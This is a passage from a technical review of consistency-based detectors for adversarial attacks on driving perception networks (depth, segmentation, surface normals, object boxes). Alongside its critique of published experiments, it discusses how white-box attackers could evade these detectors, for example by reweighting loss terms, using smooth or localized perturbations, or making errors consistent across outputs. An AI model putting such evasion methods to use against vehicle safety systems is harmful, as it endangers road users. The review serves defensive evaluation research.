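| 8 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 96% |

Real streets are less uniform than this patch and their clean scores start lower, so the ceiling can't be used to predict the detection rate. But the ceiling falls sharply over the same range of strengths in which the detection rate rises. FGSM would have nearly the same effect as Gaussian noise. If neighbouring pixels moved up or down independently, their average difference would be ε, almost as large as with Gaussian noise. This could explain why their detection rates are so similar.

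The same explanation fits salt-and-pepper noise. In a mid-grey image, turning a pixel black or white changes it by about 128, so an average strength of ε = 8 requires changing only 0.4% of the pixels. Around 62% of windows measuring 11 by 11 pixels would then have no altered pixels, so their image edges would stay the same. On KITTI, the detector flags only 12% of images with this noise. At ε = 16, the noise changes 1.6% of pixels, only about 15% of windows have no altered pixels, and the detection rate rises to 99%. The detector evidently depends on how widely a perturbation spreads across the image, which is also why Chen and colleagues suspect that it would do worse against local perturbations.

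The version with binary edges provides further evidence. It keeps only the strongest 5% of edges, which removes most of the faint edges that noise creates but should largely preserve the outlines of cars and buildings. If the detector relied on those outlines moving or disappearing, it should still have worked fairly well, but its detection rate for FGSM at ε = 8 on KITTI fell from 97% to 38%. Klingner and colleagues conclude that continuous changes in edge strength are important for detection, which is compatible with the detector relying largely on noise. However, binary edges also discard weak depth edges, so the result does not isolate the effect of image noise.

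Of the three checks, only the segmentation–depth check compares two predictions without using the image. Klingner and colleagues report its average score on clean images but not its detection rate when used alone. Without that figure, readers cannot tell from the experiments how much cross-task consistency contributes. Another useful test would pair each attacked image with the depth map and segmentation predicted from its clean version. Because those predictions would be undamaged, any alarms above the normal false positive rate would have to come from noise in the image.

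An alarm about random noise can be useful, because heavy noise can also ruin depth and segmentation, and the planning software should receive a warning when it does. But the alarm rate does not track the damage. Noise from a camera in poor light could set off the detector while the network's outputs are still correct, whereas a PGD attack of the same strength could do more harm and raise fewer alarms.

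### Attacks on segmentation, depth or both

In a separate experiment, Klingner and colleagues varied the target of the PGD attack. The segmentation-only results are identical to the PGD results in the main comparison, so the attack there targeted only segmentation. In the last two rows below, the attacker also tries to keep the edges consistent, giving that goal a weight of 0.01 or 1.

| Attack aims at | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | KITTI, ε = 16 | KITTI, ε = 32 | Cityscapes, ε = 2 | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 |
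|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 | 37 | 85 | 100 |
| Depth | 16 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 75 | 100 |
| Both | 26 | 74 | 98 | 93 | 39 | 84 | 100 |
| Both, plus edge agreement (0.01) | 28 | 76 | 99 | 93 | 36 | 85 | 99 |
| Both, plus edge agreement (1) | 28 | 77 | 96 | 94 | 38 | 83 | 99 |

The detector catches strong depth and segmentation attacks at similar rates, but it misses more of the weaker depth attacks. At ε = 4 on KITTI, it flags 16% of depth attacks and 31% of segmentation attacks. On Cityscapes, the gap at the same strength is ten percentage points. Klingner and colleagues describe the results for the two attack types as similar, which is accurate only for strong perturbations.

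They also report that attacking both tasks improves detection because damage to both outputs makes them less consistent with each other, but the figures barely support this. Averaged over all six strengths, the detection rate on KITTI is 50.0% for segmentation attacks and 50.5% for joint attacks. On Cityscapes it is 71.8% for both. These figures better support the conclusion that a joint attack is no better than a segmentation attack at evading this detector. If noise in the image causes many of the alarms, it would make sense that the choice of target matters so little.

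On KITTI, the detection rate for PGD attacks that target segmentation oddly falls from 96% at ε = 16 to 91% at ε = 32, whereas it stays at 100% for attacks on depth alone. This is possibly because a very strong attack leaves only a few large regions in the segmentation. Large areas without class boundaries could then match smooth areas of the depth map, raising the segmentation–depth score even though both predictions were wrong.

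### An attacker who knows the detector

The rows with edge agreement are a white-box test of the detector. The attacker knows that the detector looks for inconsistent edges and tries to raise

J_attack = J_depth + J_seg − w · J_edge

where J_depth and J_seg measure the errors in the two predictions and J_edge is the edge-consistency loss from training. Subtracting J_edge rewards the attacker for keeping the edges consistent. Klingner and colleagues tried w = 0.01 and w = 1, and neither made a clear difference to the detection rate. They conclude that even an attacker with white-box knowledge cannot easily fool the detector.

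They suggest that the attacker's aims conflict. A perturbation that ruins the predictions tends to make them disagree with the image, and restoring the agreement tends to repair the predictions. Each step of the attack also changes the image, so an edge that matched the predictions before the step may not match them afterwards.

A simpler possibility is that the edge term was too weak to influence the attack. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel value. Suppose that raising a pixel value increases the sum of the two prediction losses at a rate of 0.6 and J_edge at a rate of 0.1. With w = 1, the combined rate is 0.5, so PGD raises the pixel value, as it would without the edge term. The direction changes only when w exceeds 6. The edge loss is an average similarity score with a limited range, while the segmentation loss can keep growing as the network becomes confidently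 wrong, so the edge term could easily be too small to change the sign at most pixels.

Chen and colleagues describe this problem in the informed attack on their own detector. The loss with the larger scale can dominate the gradients, so the attacker has to adjust the weights to balance the losses. They tried a range of weightings, up to one that weighted the consistency term 199 times as heavily as the prediction losses. The 2022 experiment tried only two weightings and found almost identical detection rates, so its results don't show whether the detector was robust or the attack put too little weight on evading it.

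The attacker also optimised J_edge as a substitute for the detector's scores, which provide no useful gradient. A perturbation could therefore improve J_edge without improving the scores. J_edge also averages all three pairs, but an attacker needs to keep only two of the three scores above their thresholds and could ignore the hardest pair.

The attack's goal is also crude. It is designed to make depth and segmentation as wrong as possible everywhere, which disturbs edges all over the image. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash might only need to shift one distance or relabel one pedestrian, which would disturb the edges far less. If image noise does trigger many of the alarms, the attacker could also favour smooth perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels by nearly the same amount and create few new edges. The 2022 tests did not include either strategy.

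Still, Klingner and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector, which some later work does not do. *AD²* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks on the camera signals of self-driving systems, assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the detection mechanism and leaves adaptive attacks to future research.

### Orthogonal-PGD

The 2022 experiments include one more attack that can take a detector into account. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduced it because attacks that add together the two aims of fooling the network and evading the detector often put too much of the perturbation into one of them. They may evade the detector by far more than necessary while the network still classifies the image correctly, or fool the network by far more than necessary while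 the detector still flags the image.

Orthogonal-PGD works on one aim at a time. If the network still gives the right answer, the attack takes a step to fool it. Once the network is wrong, the attack takes a step to lower the detector's suspicion. Before each step, it removes the part of the gradient that would affect the other aim. For a step against the network, the direction is

g_network − [(g_network · g_detector) / (g_detector · g_detector)] · g_detector

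where g_network is the direction that fools the network fastest and g_detector is the gradient of the detector's score. For example, take an image with two pixel values, with g_network = (3, 1) and g_detector = (1, 0). The formula gives (0, 1). A small step in this direction still makes the network more wrong, since it follows part of g_network, but to a first approximation it does not change the detector's score.

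Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack and a simpler variant on four published detectors for image classifiers. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most about 8 and succeeded 100% of the time against all four detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. The detectors' original evaluations had reported attack success rates of at most 13%.

One of the four detectors partly resembles the edge-consistency detector. It sorts the differences between adjacent pixels into discrete steps, so its exact output can't be used to compute gradients. Bryniarski and colleagues built a smooth approximation, trained a substitute detector on it and used the substitute's gradients. With a maximum change of only 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, 98.8% of their attacks succeeded at a 5% false positive rate.

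Orthogonal-PGD did much less well against the edge-consistency detector. On Cityscapes, the detector caught 89% of attacked images at ε = 4 and all of them at ε = 8. On KITTI, it caught 62% at ε = 8, the lowest rate for any of the four attacks at that strength, and 99% at ε = 16. Klingner and colleagues present this as evidence that the detector is strong, because the same attack had defeated several others.

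The evidence is weaker than it looks because Orthogonal-PGD must be tailored to each target. Klingner and colleagues ran it with its standard settings. They say it implicitly optimises against their detector, but do not specify which smooth score supplied the detector's gradient. The rule for switching between the attack's aims must also be redefined for segmentation. With an image classifier, the attack can check whether one label is wrong, but a segmentation has a label for every pixel, so someone must decide how many wrong labels count as success. Bryniarski and colleagues themselves warn against applying the attack blindly and say evaluators must adapt it to each defence's design. The 2022 result shows that one standard version of Orthogonal-PGD usually fails against strong settings of this detector, but leaves open what a tailored version could achieve.

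### The cost of false alarms

At 20 images per second, a vote that flags 5% of clean images would produce one false alarm per second on average. If the 5% applies to each check and the checks are independent, the vote would flag 0.7% of clean images, or one about every seven seconds.

Attacks would presumably be rare, so almost every alarm would be false. If one frame in 100,000 were attacked, ten million frames, or about 139 hours of driving, would contain 100 attacked frames. Even if the detector caught all 100, it would also flag about 500,000 clean frames, so only one alarm in 5,000 would be real. At the 71% detection rate for PGD at ε = 8 on KITTI, about one alarm in 7,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch every attack and flag no more than about one clean frame in 100,000.

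Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it and finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. When 0.01% are attacks, the share drops to 0.9%, but the AUC stays the same and so does not reveal the problem.

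A car could reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting, but this would delay its response to a real attack. If frames were independent, a run of five false alarms would begin only about once in 44 hours. Waiting would help much less than that, because frames a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a hard shadow that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next.

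For this reason, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a run of consecutive alarms as one event. Their monitor predicts whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision, so its detection rates are not comparable with the edge-consistency detector's, but it has the same problem with false alarms. They give one false alarm per hour as an example of a rate relevant to deployment and note that their 50 minutes of validation driving are too short to measure it. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) also argues that a monitor for a fleet of automated vehicles needs a low false positive rate, because the operator can examine only a limited number of alarms.

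At 20 frames per second, one isolated false alarm per hour means flagging one clean frame in 72,000. The 200 KITTI images are too few to establish a rate that low. Klingner and colleagues show that a threshold can catch every KITTI image attacked with FGSM at ε = 16 without any false alarms. But zero false alarms in 200 images is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or one every three or four seconds. A threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss more of the weaker attacks. For FGSM at ε = 4 on KITTI, detecting about 90% of attacks requires a false positive rate of 20%, or four false alarms per second.

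## Surface normals and other outputs checked against depth

Depth and segmentation constrain each other only loosely. Distance often jumps where the class changes, but inside the outline of a building, the class gives no information about how distance varies. Surface normals and depth are more closely related, because the direction a surface faces follows from how its distance changes across the image. A network that predicts both gives two estimates of the same shape, so a detector could compare them at every pixel of a smooth surface, not just along outlines.

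### From slope to normal

The calculation is simplest in an orthographic view, where all lines of sight are parallel. Let p be the number of metres by which the distance grows for every metre to the right, and q the same for every metre downwards. The normal on the visible side of the surface is

n = (p, q, −1) / √(p² + q² + 1)

The surface normal's three components give its direction along axes that point right, down and away from the camera. A wall that squarely faces the camera has p = q = 0, so its normal is (0, 0, −1), which points straight back at the camera.

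A wall that is 10 metres away at its left end and recedes by 0.75 metres for every metre to the right has p = 0.75 and q = 0, so the depth map implies a normal of (0.75, 0, −1)/1.25 = (0.6, 0, −0.8). If the normals decoder also predicts (0.6, 0, −0.8), the two outputs match. If it predicts (0, 0, −1), the cosine of the angle between the two normals is 0.8, so the angle is about 37°.

| Predicted depth of the wall | Predicted normal | Angle between the outputs |
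|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0° |
| Correct | Facing the camera | 37° |
| 10 metres everywhere | Correct | 37° |
| 10 metres everywhere | Facing the camera | 0° |
| Correct slope, but 5 metres too far away | Correct | 0° |

A 37° mismatch shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which. In the fourth row, both outputs are wrong in the same way, so the check finds no mismatch. The check also misses the error in the last row, because the slope doesn't depend on where the wall starts. With a real camera, the equivalent error is multiplying every distance by the same number, which the edge-consistency detector misses too.

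Because of perspective, neighbouring pixels are further apart on a distant surface than on a near one, so a check must divide the change in depth by this spacing to obtain the slope. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the spacing is about 1 cm on a surface 10 metres away. Dividing by such a small distance makes the check sensitive to tiny errors. If the depth of one pixel on that surface is wrong by 1 cm, or 0.1%, the slope changes by 1, which makes a surface that faces the camera appear tilted by 45°.

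Researchers already use the relation to train networks. *Taskology* (2020) computes normals from predicted depth and penalises any difference from the predicted normals. This improved both outputs when networks trained on simulated rooms were applied to real ones. *M2H* (Udugama, Vosselman and Nex, 2025) uses a similar penalty, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two normals, for a network that also predicts segmentation and edges. Its formula uses the depth change between neighbouring pixels as the slope, without dividing by the physical distance between the points they show. With depth in metres, a wall at 45° would then appear to face the camera almost directly. This may do little harm in a training penalty with a small weight, but a detector would need the full calculation.

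### Disagreement on clean images

Depth determines surface normals exactly, but networks predict both with some error. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (Sun, Oh et al., 2026) measured the angle between predicted normals and those derived from predicted depth on clean images from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes. The table compares the paper's unified network, UniD, with a set of separate networks and with a system that gives each task its own decoder on top of DINOv3, an existing image encoder with frozen weights.

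| System | Average angle between the two outputs | Pixels with an angle below 11.25° | Average error of the predicted normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniD, one network for all tasks | 22.6° | 39.0% | 14.6° |
| A separate network for each task | 23.9° | 39.0% | 15.4° |
| Fixed DINOv3 encoder, separate decoders | 36.0° | 14.1% | 16.0° |

Even in the best system, the two outputs differ by more than 11.25° at most pixels. The wall's 37° mismatch in the example would barely stand out in the DINOv3 system, where the average mismatch is 36°. A detector would have to look for a change over a large area or compare each image with the usual level of disagreement.

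Most of the extra disagreement in the DINOv3 system probably comes from its depth map, because its predicted normals are nearly as accurate as UniD's. If the predicted normals are 16° off on average and differ from the depth-derived normals by an average of 36°, the depth-derived normals must be at least 20° off on average, assuming both averages cover the same pixels. A depth map can have roughly the right distances and still have poor slopes.

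### Inference-path invariance

*Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of check from one pair of outputs to many. In its example, an object detector finds a ball where a depth network finds a flat surface, so at least one of them must be wrong. The general principle, inference-path invariance, is that a prediction should be the same whichever intermediate predictions lead to it. A network can predict surface normals directly from the image, or it can predict depth or shading first and derive the normals from that. If these routes give different normals, at least one of the predictions is wrong.

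Zamir and colleagues train a neural network to predict normals from depth instead of using the geometric formula. They do the same for other pairs of tasks, which lets them compare outputs that have no known formula relating them. However, each learned mapping makes its own errors.

The smallest unit of their method is a triangle formed by the image and two predictions. Let d and n be the true depth and normals of image x, and let M be the learned mapping from depth to normals. The triangle loss is

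L_triangle = |depth(x) − d| + |M(depth(x)) − normals(x)| + |normals(x) − n|

The outer terms measure the error of each prediction, and the middle term measures the disagreement between the two routes to the normals.

This loss requires training both networks together. Two predictions can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the truth, so Zamir and colleagues replace the middle term with the sum of each route's distance from the true normals. They can then train the depth network separately on |depth(x) − d| + |M(depth(x)) − n|.

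The mapping's own errors are still a problem. If M tilted every normal by 5°, a perfect depth map would incur a penalty, and training would distort the depth to compensate. The final version therefore passes the true depth through the mapping as well:

L_depth = |depth(x) − d| + |M(depth(x)) − M(d)|

When the predicted depth is correct, both terms are now zero, even if the mapping is poor. The loss also no longer needs the true normals. The second term puts more weight on depth errors that matter for the normals, such as a small ripple on a wall.

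Zamir and colleagues used ten domains, including the image itself, depth, normals, shading, curvature, segmentation and several kinds of edges and keypoints. Mapping every domain to every other would require 90 networks and create 5,760 paths of two or three steps. Training on all of them at once is impractical, so their procedure repeatedly picks the network and path with the largest loss, starting with the short paths.

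### A shared encoder does not make predictions consistent

The decoders of a multi-task network do not automatically agree, even though they work from the same features. Zamir and colleagues found that a conventional multi-task network's predictions were much less consistent than those of networks trained with the consistency loss.

They also derived depth from each network's predicted normals and compared it with the true depth. The table shows the errors, multiplied by 100, on Replica, a collection of detailed indoor reconstructions. For the comparison, they retrained GeoNet, an earlier method built on the geometric relation between depth and normals.

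| Method | Error of the normals | Error of depth derived from the normals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for normals | 4.96 | 4.69 |
| Shared encoder, several decoders | 6.03 | 5.58 |
| GeoNet, retrained | 4.70 | 4.62 |
| Network trained for consistency | 4.80 | 2.07 |
| Same guess for every image | 16.02 | 4.75 |

The shared encoder did worse than separate networks on both measures. Depth derived from its normals was less accurate than a fixed guess that ignored the image. Compared with separate training, consistency training more than halved the error of the derived depth but barely changed the error of the normals themselves. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the training directly penalised errors that appear when a mapping turns the normals into another output.

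The DINOv3 result supports the same conclusion with newer networks. Its decoders all used the same features, yet the depth and normals they predicted disagreed more than those from entirely separate networks. UniD also shares most of its computation, but Sun and colleagues trained the shared part on all the tasks together, and its outputs agreed slightly better than those of separate networks. Joint training therefore seems to matter more than sharing computation. A shared encoder doesn't guarantee that a detector will find low disagreement on clean images.

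### Consistency Energy

Zamir and colleagues turn the disagreement among paths into a single score, the Consistency Energy. For normals, they convert each of the other predictions to normals and measure the distance from the directly predicted normals. They then subtract that path's average distance over the dataset, divide by the standard deviation of those distances, and average the results over all paths.

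Suppose there are three paths with these distances:

| Path to the normals | Distance on this image | Usual distance | Standard deviation | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By way of depth | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| By way of curvature | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| By way of shading | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.5 |

The energy is the average of the last column, 1.0, so the paths disagree more than usual on this image. Standardising prevents a path that is always inaccurate from dominating the score. The calculation doesn't require ground-truth labels, so a system could run it while in use. It can also produce a separate value for every pixel.

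On test images from Taskonomy, the dataset also used for training, the energy correlated with the true error at r = 0.67. This correlation is strong, but a linear fit to the energy explains less than half of the variation in error (r² = 0.45). Some images will have large errors but little disagreement.

The energy also separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The familiar images again came from Taskonomy, and the unfamiliar ones came from ApolloScape, a dataset of real driving scenes, and CocoDoom, a dataset of images from the video game *Doom*. The AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.51 for OC-NN, an existing method for finding unusual inputs. The conference's web abstract for Zamir and colleagues gives 0.99, but 0.95 is the better figure to use because it appears in both the later version of the paper and the conference version on the project's website.

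Roads and video-game corridors look very different from photographs of rooms, so a program that only recognised the type of scene might separate them too. OC-NN was a weak baseline, performing at roughly chance level. A test with blur is closer to the problem of small changes. As Zamir and colleagues blurred Taskonomy images more, the energy and the true error rose together.

These results all concern ordinary images and natural shift, meaning a change of scene or image quality not designed to fool the network. Zamir and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations to future work. They attribute the energy to different paths failing in different ways on an unfamiliar image. The same may happen under a simple attack, but not necessarily under an adaptive one.

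### Many paths under attack

Some members of the same group tested a related idea under attack. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) predict normals, depth or shading along several paths and merge the results. Each path applies a simple image filter, such as edge extraction, colour removal, blurring or sharpening, and a separate network makes a prediction from the filtered image. The paths therefore do not run through other tasks such as depth.

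Each network also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction at every pixel. The merged prediction weights each path by the inverse of its variance, so if two paths have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Networks often estimate low uncertainty even when a distorted image has ruined their predictions. Yeo and colleagues therefore train them further on heavily distorted images, so that they estimate high uncertainty on such images.

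The attack was iterated FGSM with up to 20 steps, applied to indoor Taskonomy images. The table shows prediction errors multiplied by 100.

| Method | Normals, ε = 4 | Normals, ε = 8 | Normals, ε = 16 | Depth, ε = 4 | Depth, ε = 8 | Depth, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.53 | 13.03 | 14.37 | 6.76 | 8.36 | 9.80 |
| Several networks, all using the original image | 11.13 | 13.36 | 15.65 | 6.68 | 8.27 | 10.52 |
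| Merged paths | 8.89 | 10.40 | 12.77 | 4.99 | 5.93 | 6.75 |
| Network trained on the same attacks | 5.74 | 5.45 | 5.53 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 2.74 |

At ε = 8, merging the paths reduced the error by 20% for normals and 29% for depth compared with a single network. Combining several networks that all use the original image hardly helped, so the benefit seems to come from the different filters. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the filters make it harder for one perturbation to fool every path. The filters are differentiable, so they don't protect the network merely by hiding its gradients. Adversarial training worked much better, although that network was trained on the same attacks used in the test.

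These experiments measure robustness and include no alarm, so they have no detection rate or false positive rate. They indirectly support a detector based on disagreement among paths, because paths that respond differently to an attack should disagree more. But the table gives only the error of the merged result, which can improve because one path stays accurate or because the errors of several paths partly cancel. Without the spread among paths on clean and attacked images, we can't tell how well a threshold on that spread would detect attacks.

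### Better agreement without better depth

A later experiment shows that a consistency score can improve while the prediction does not. In *Rapid Network Adaptation*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2023) gave an existing depth network images with defocus blur and adjusted its weights to improve a substitute score that doesn't require the true depth. They tried three such scores: the network's own uncertainty, its error in predicting the edges in the image, and the mismatch between its predicted depth and a few depth points reconstructed from several views of the scene.

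All three scores improved, but only improving the third also reduced the true depth error. The experiment used natural blur and changed the network's weights, whereas an attacker changes the image. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement as proof of accuracy. The third score used information from other views, which could reveal errors shared by the predictions from one image.

*Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* (2019) also uses a reference depth map to find the attacked pixels in an image. Its main experiments assume that the attacker can't alter the reference. If the attacker can, the paper proposes recording the smallest and largest depth that a fixed sensor normally measures at each pixel, so that the system can recognise implausible values. This suits a camera above a public square, but in a moving car the normal range at a given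 pixel changes constantly. A car would need an independent measurement, such as one from a laser scanner, and the check would then no longer rely only on predictions from one camera image.

### The missing test on roads

Nobody appears to have tested whether a driving detector that compares surface normals with depth works under adversarial attack. Chen and colleagues suggest motion and segmentation as another pair to compare, and note that each new combination needs its own features and its own score. Mao and colleagues attacked networks that also predict normals, but did not build a detector.

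A shortage of suitable road data may be part of the reason. Udugama and colleagues evaluate normals on indoor images but report only segmentation and depth on Cityscapes. Sun and colleagues train their model to predict normals on synthetic images that include driving scenes, then test it on indoor collections and an animated film. Their average disagreement of 22.6° could be quite different on a road, where large flat areas should lower it but distant objects cover only a few pixels.

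A useful experiment would measure the angle between predicted and depth-derived normals on clean road images, and set the threshold for a fixed false positive rate. It would then test attacks on depth alone, on normals alone and on both together, and finally an attack that includes the angle in its loss. This last attack is easier to set up than a similar attack on the edge-consistency detector, because the angle changes smoothly with both depth and normals. An attacker could search directly for a perturbation that tilts a surface by the same amount in both outputs, as in the fourth row of the wall example.

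## Checking object boxes against instance masks

A consistency check can also compare whole objects instead of pixels. Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm run an object detector and an instance segmentation model on the same image. The detector draws a labelled box around each car, pedestrian or sign, and the segmentation model outlines each one with a mask. The researchers then count how many objects both models find. On a clean image, the two models should find largely the same objects.

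The check uses only these lists, so noise in the image can't lower the score unless it changes a prediction. With the edge-consistency detector, by contrast, faint noise may cause many of the alarms.

### Matches and the consistency score

A box and a mask match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The segmentation model also gives a box for each mask, and the overlap is the intersection over union of the two boxes. Chen and colleagues give 50% as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, two boxes with the same label, each 100 pixels wide and high, match if one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, because they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, or 67%. At 40 pixels, they share 6,000 of 14,000, or 43%, and don't match. The check doesn't use the mask's exact shape, so it misses a badly wrong outline inside a correct box.

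If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg and M of them match, the consistency score C is the harmonic mean of the two matching shares:

C_det = M / N_det

C_seg = M / N_seg

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg) = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches, the matched shares are 0.60 for boxes and 0.75 for masks, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 12/18, or 0.67. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, which is useful because these attacks often produce many false objects. If the detector drew 100 boxes and 8 matched all 8 masks, the shares would be 0.08 and 1. Their ordinary average would be 0.54, but their harmonic mean would be 0.15.

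The detector raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold. In plots for one of their object detectors, Chen and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and a threshold of 0.2 would miss attacks.

Every object counts equally, so the effect of one missing object depends on how many others there are. In the table, the two models disagree on only one object, which the detector misses.

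| Objects in the scene | Boxes | Masks | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 0.97 |

Hiding one pedestrian in a busy street would therefore barely change the score. Chen and colleagues describe their method as effective wherever the perturbation is, but this can only be true if the perturbation changes a large enough share of the objects. The score is also undefined when neither model finds anything, so a carmaker would have to decide separately how to treat an empty road.

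### Thirty pairs under attack

Chen and colleagues tested six object detectors and five segmentation models, which make 30 pairs. Each model has its own backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. Most are ResNets, a type of convolutional network, with 50 or 101 layers. The others, Swin-T and PVT, are transformers, which relate distant parts of the image more directly.

Chen and colleagues attacked each of the eleven models separately on 1,000 clean images from BDD100K, using 40 steps of PGD with a maximum change of 16 per pixel value. The attack raised the sum of the model's classification and localisation losses. They then ran all the models on all eleven sets of attacked images to measure how much an attack on one model also damages the others. The table gives the mAP of six of the models under three of the attacks.

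| Model and backbone | Clean | Attack on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Attack on Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Attack on Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Object detectors* | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 8.8 | 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 22.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 23.1 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 24.8 |
| *Segmentation models* | | | | |
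| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 13.4 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

How well an attack transfers between models depends more on their backbones than on the rest of their design. An attack on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone reduces RetinaNet's mAP to 2.2 when RetinaNet has the same backbone, but Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone keeps an mAP of 17.0. The attack also transfers from object detection to instance segmentation, cutting Mask R-CNN's mAP from 19.8 to 1.5.

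Every pair of models reached an AUC above 0.85, whichever model was attacked. Most pairs exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The models in the best pairs had similar designs and ResNet backbones, such as Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

These results are for strong attacks. Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Maximum change per pixel value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
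|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of Faster R-CNN (attacked) | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| mAP of Mask R-CNN (same images) | 19.8 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

The reported AUC rises with attack strength, so the headline figure of 0.999 comes from the easiest setting for the detector. An attack of strength 4 already reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP by more than a third. For a carmaker, the detection rate at strengths of 4 and 8 would be more informative than the rate at 16, where even the edge-consistency detector detects nearly every attack.

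### Why similar models made the best pairs

Similar models worked best, which is surprising because if an attack on the object detector also ruins the segmentation model, no correct output remains for comparison. Chen and colleagues explain that the attack transfers between similar models but damages each output differently. Two wrong outputs can therefore differ as much as a wrong one and a correct one. After an attack on Faster R-CNN, both it and Mask R-CNN report false objects, but Faster R-CNN reports far more of them, especially riders and motorcycles, and the false objects differ in size.

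Suppose each model finds 10 objects in a clean image and 9 of them match, for a score of 0.90. Under attack, the detector reports 60 objects and the segmentation model 20, with 3 matches, so the score drops to 6/80, or 0.08.

This explains why similar pairs can work, but not why they should work better than dissimilar ones. According to Chen and colleagues, an attack on one model of a dissimilar pair transfers poorly to the other, so their outputs remain more consistent. But if the attack ruins one model's output and leaves the other's intact, hardly any objects should match. If the segmentation model in the example still reported its 10 correct objects and one of them matched one of the 60 false boxes, the score would be 2/70, or 0.03.

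Their own figures for one dissimilar pair, RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, also fit this explanation poorly. Attacking the detector cut the segmentation model's mAP by 64%, and the average consistency score fell to 0.10. Attacking the segmentation model cut the detector's mAP by only 39%, yet the score fell further, to 0.06.

The pairs also differ in how much accuracy the target kept under attack, which may explain more of the result. The ResNet models fell to an mAP of 0.2 or less, but Mask2Former kept 2.8 and Faster R-CNN with Swin-T kept 1.5. A target that still finds some real objects will match the other model on them. This fits the report by Chen and colleagues that clean and attacked images were hard to tell apart for Faster R-CNN paired with Mask2Former, particularly when Mask2Former was under attack.

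The pairs also differ in how well they agree on clean images. Similar models extract similar features, so they tend to detect the same objects and make the same mistakes. Mask2Former outputs a great many objects even on clean images. If it output 30 where the detector found 10, and 9 matched, the clean score would be only 0.45, so an attack couldn't lower it as far. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor performance, but Mask2Former has the highest clean mAP of their five segmentation models. mAP penalises extra low-confidence objects only lightly, whereas the consistency score counts every object in full. Discarding more of the low-confidence objects might therefore improve this pair considerably.

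The preference for similar models may thus partly reflect how the transformer models behaved in this test. Researchers could check this by strengthening the attacks on those models until they do as much damage as the attacks on the other models, and by tuning the confidence cut-off for each pair.

### The case for independent models

Security researchers usually recommend the opposite. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences for self-driving systems, describes consistency checking as a comparison with other, "ideally independent" sources. In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) applied this principle to image classifiers. They ran two classifiers on each image and trained a third program to recognise attacks from the pair of outputs. This detector was right more than 90% of the time on two sets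 of small images. They argued that because an attack follows the gradients of one model, two models should disagree most when their structures differ substantially. But they tested only pairs with different structures, so their results don't show whether similar pairs would do worse. The 30 pairs tested by Chen and colleagues provide a more direct comparison.

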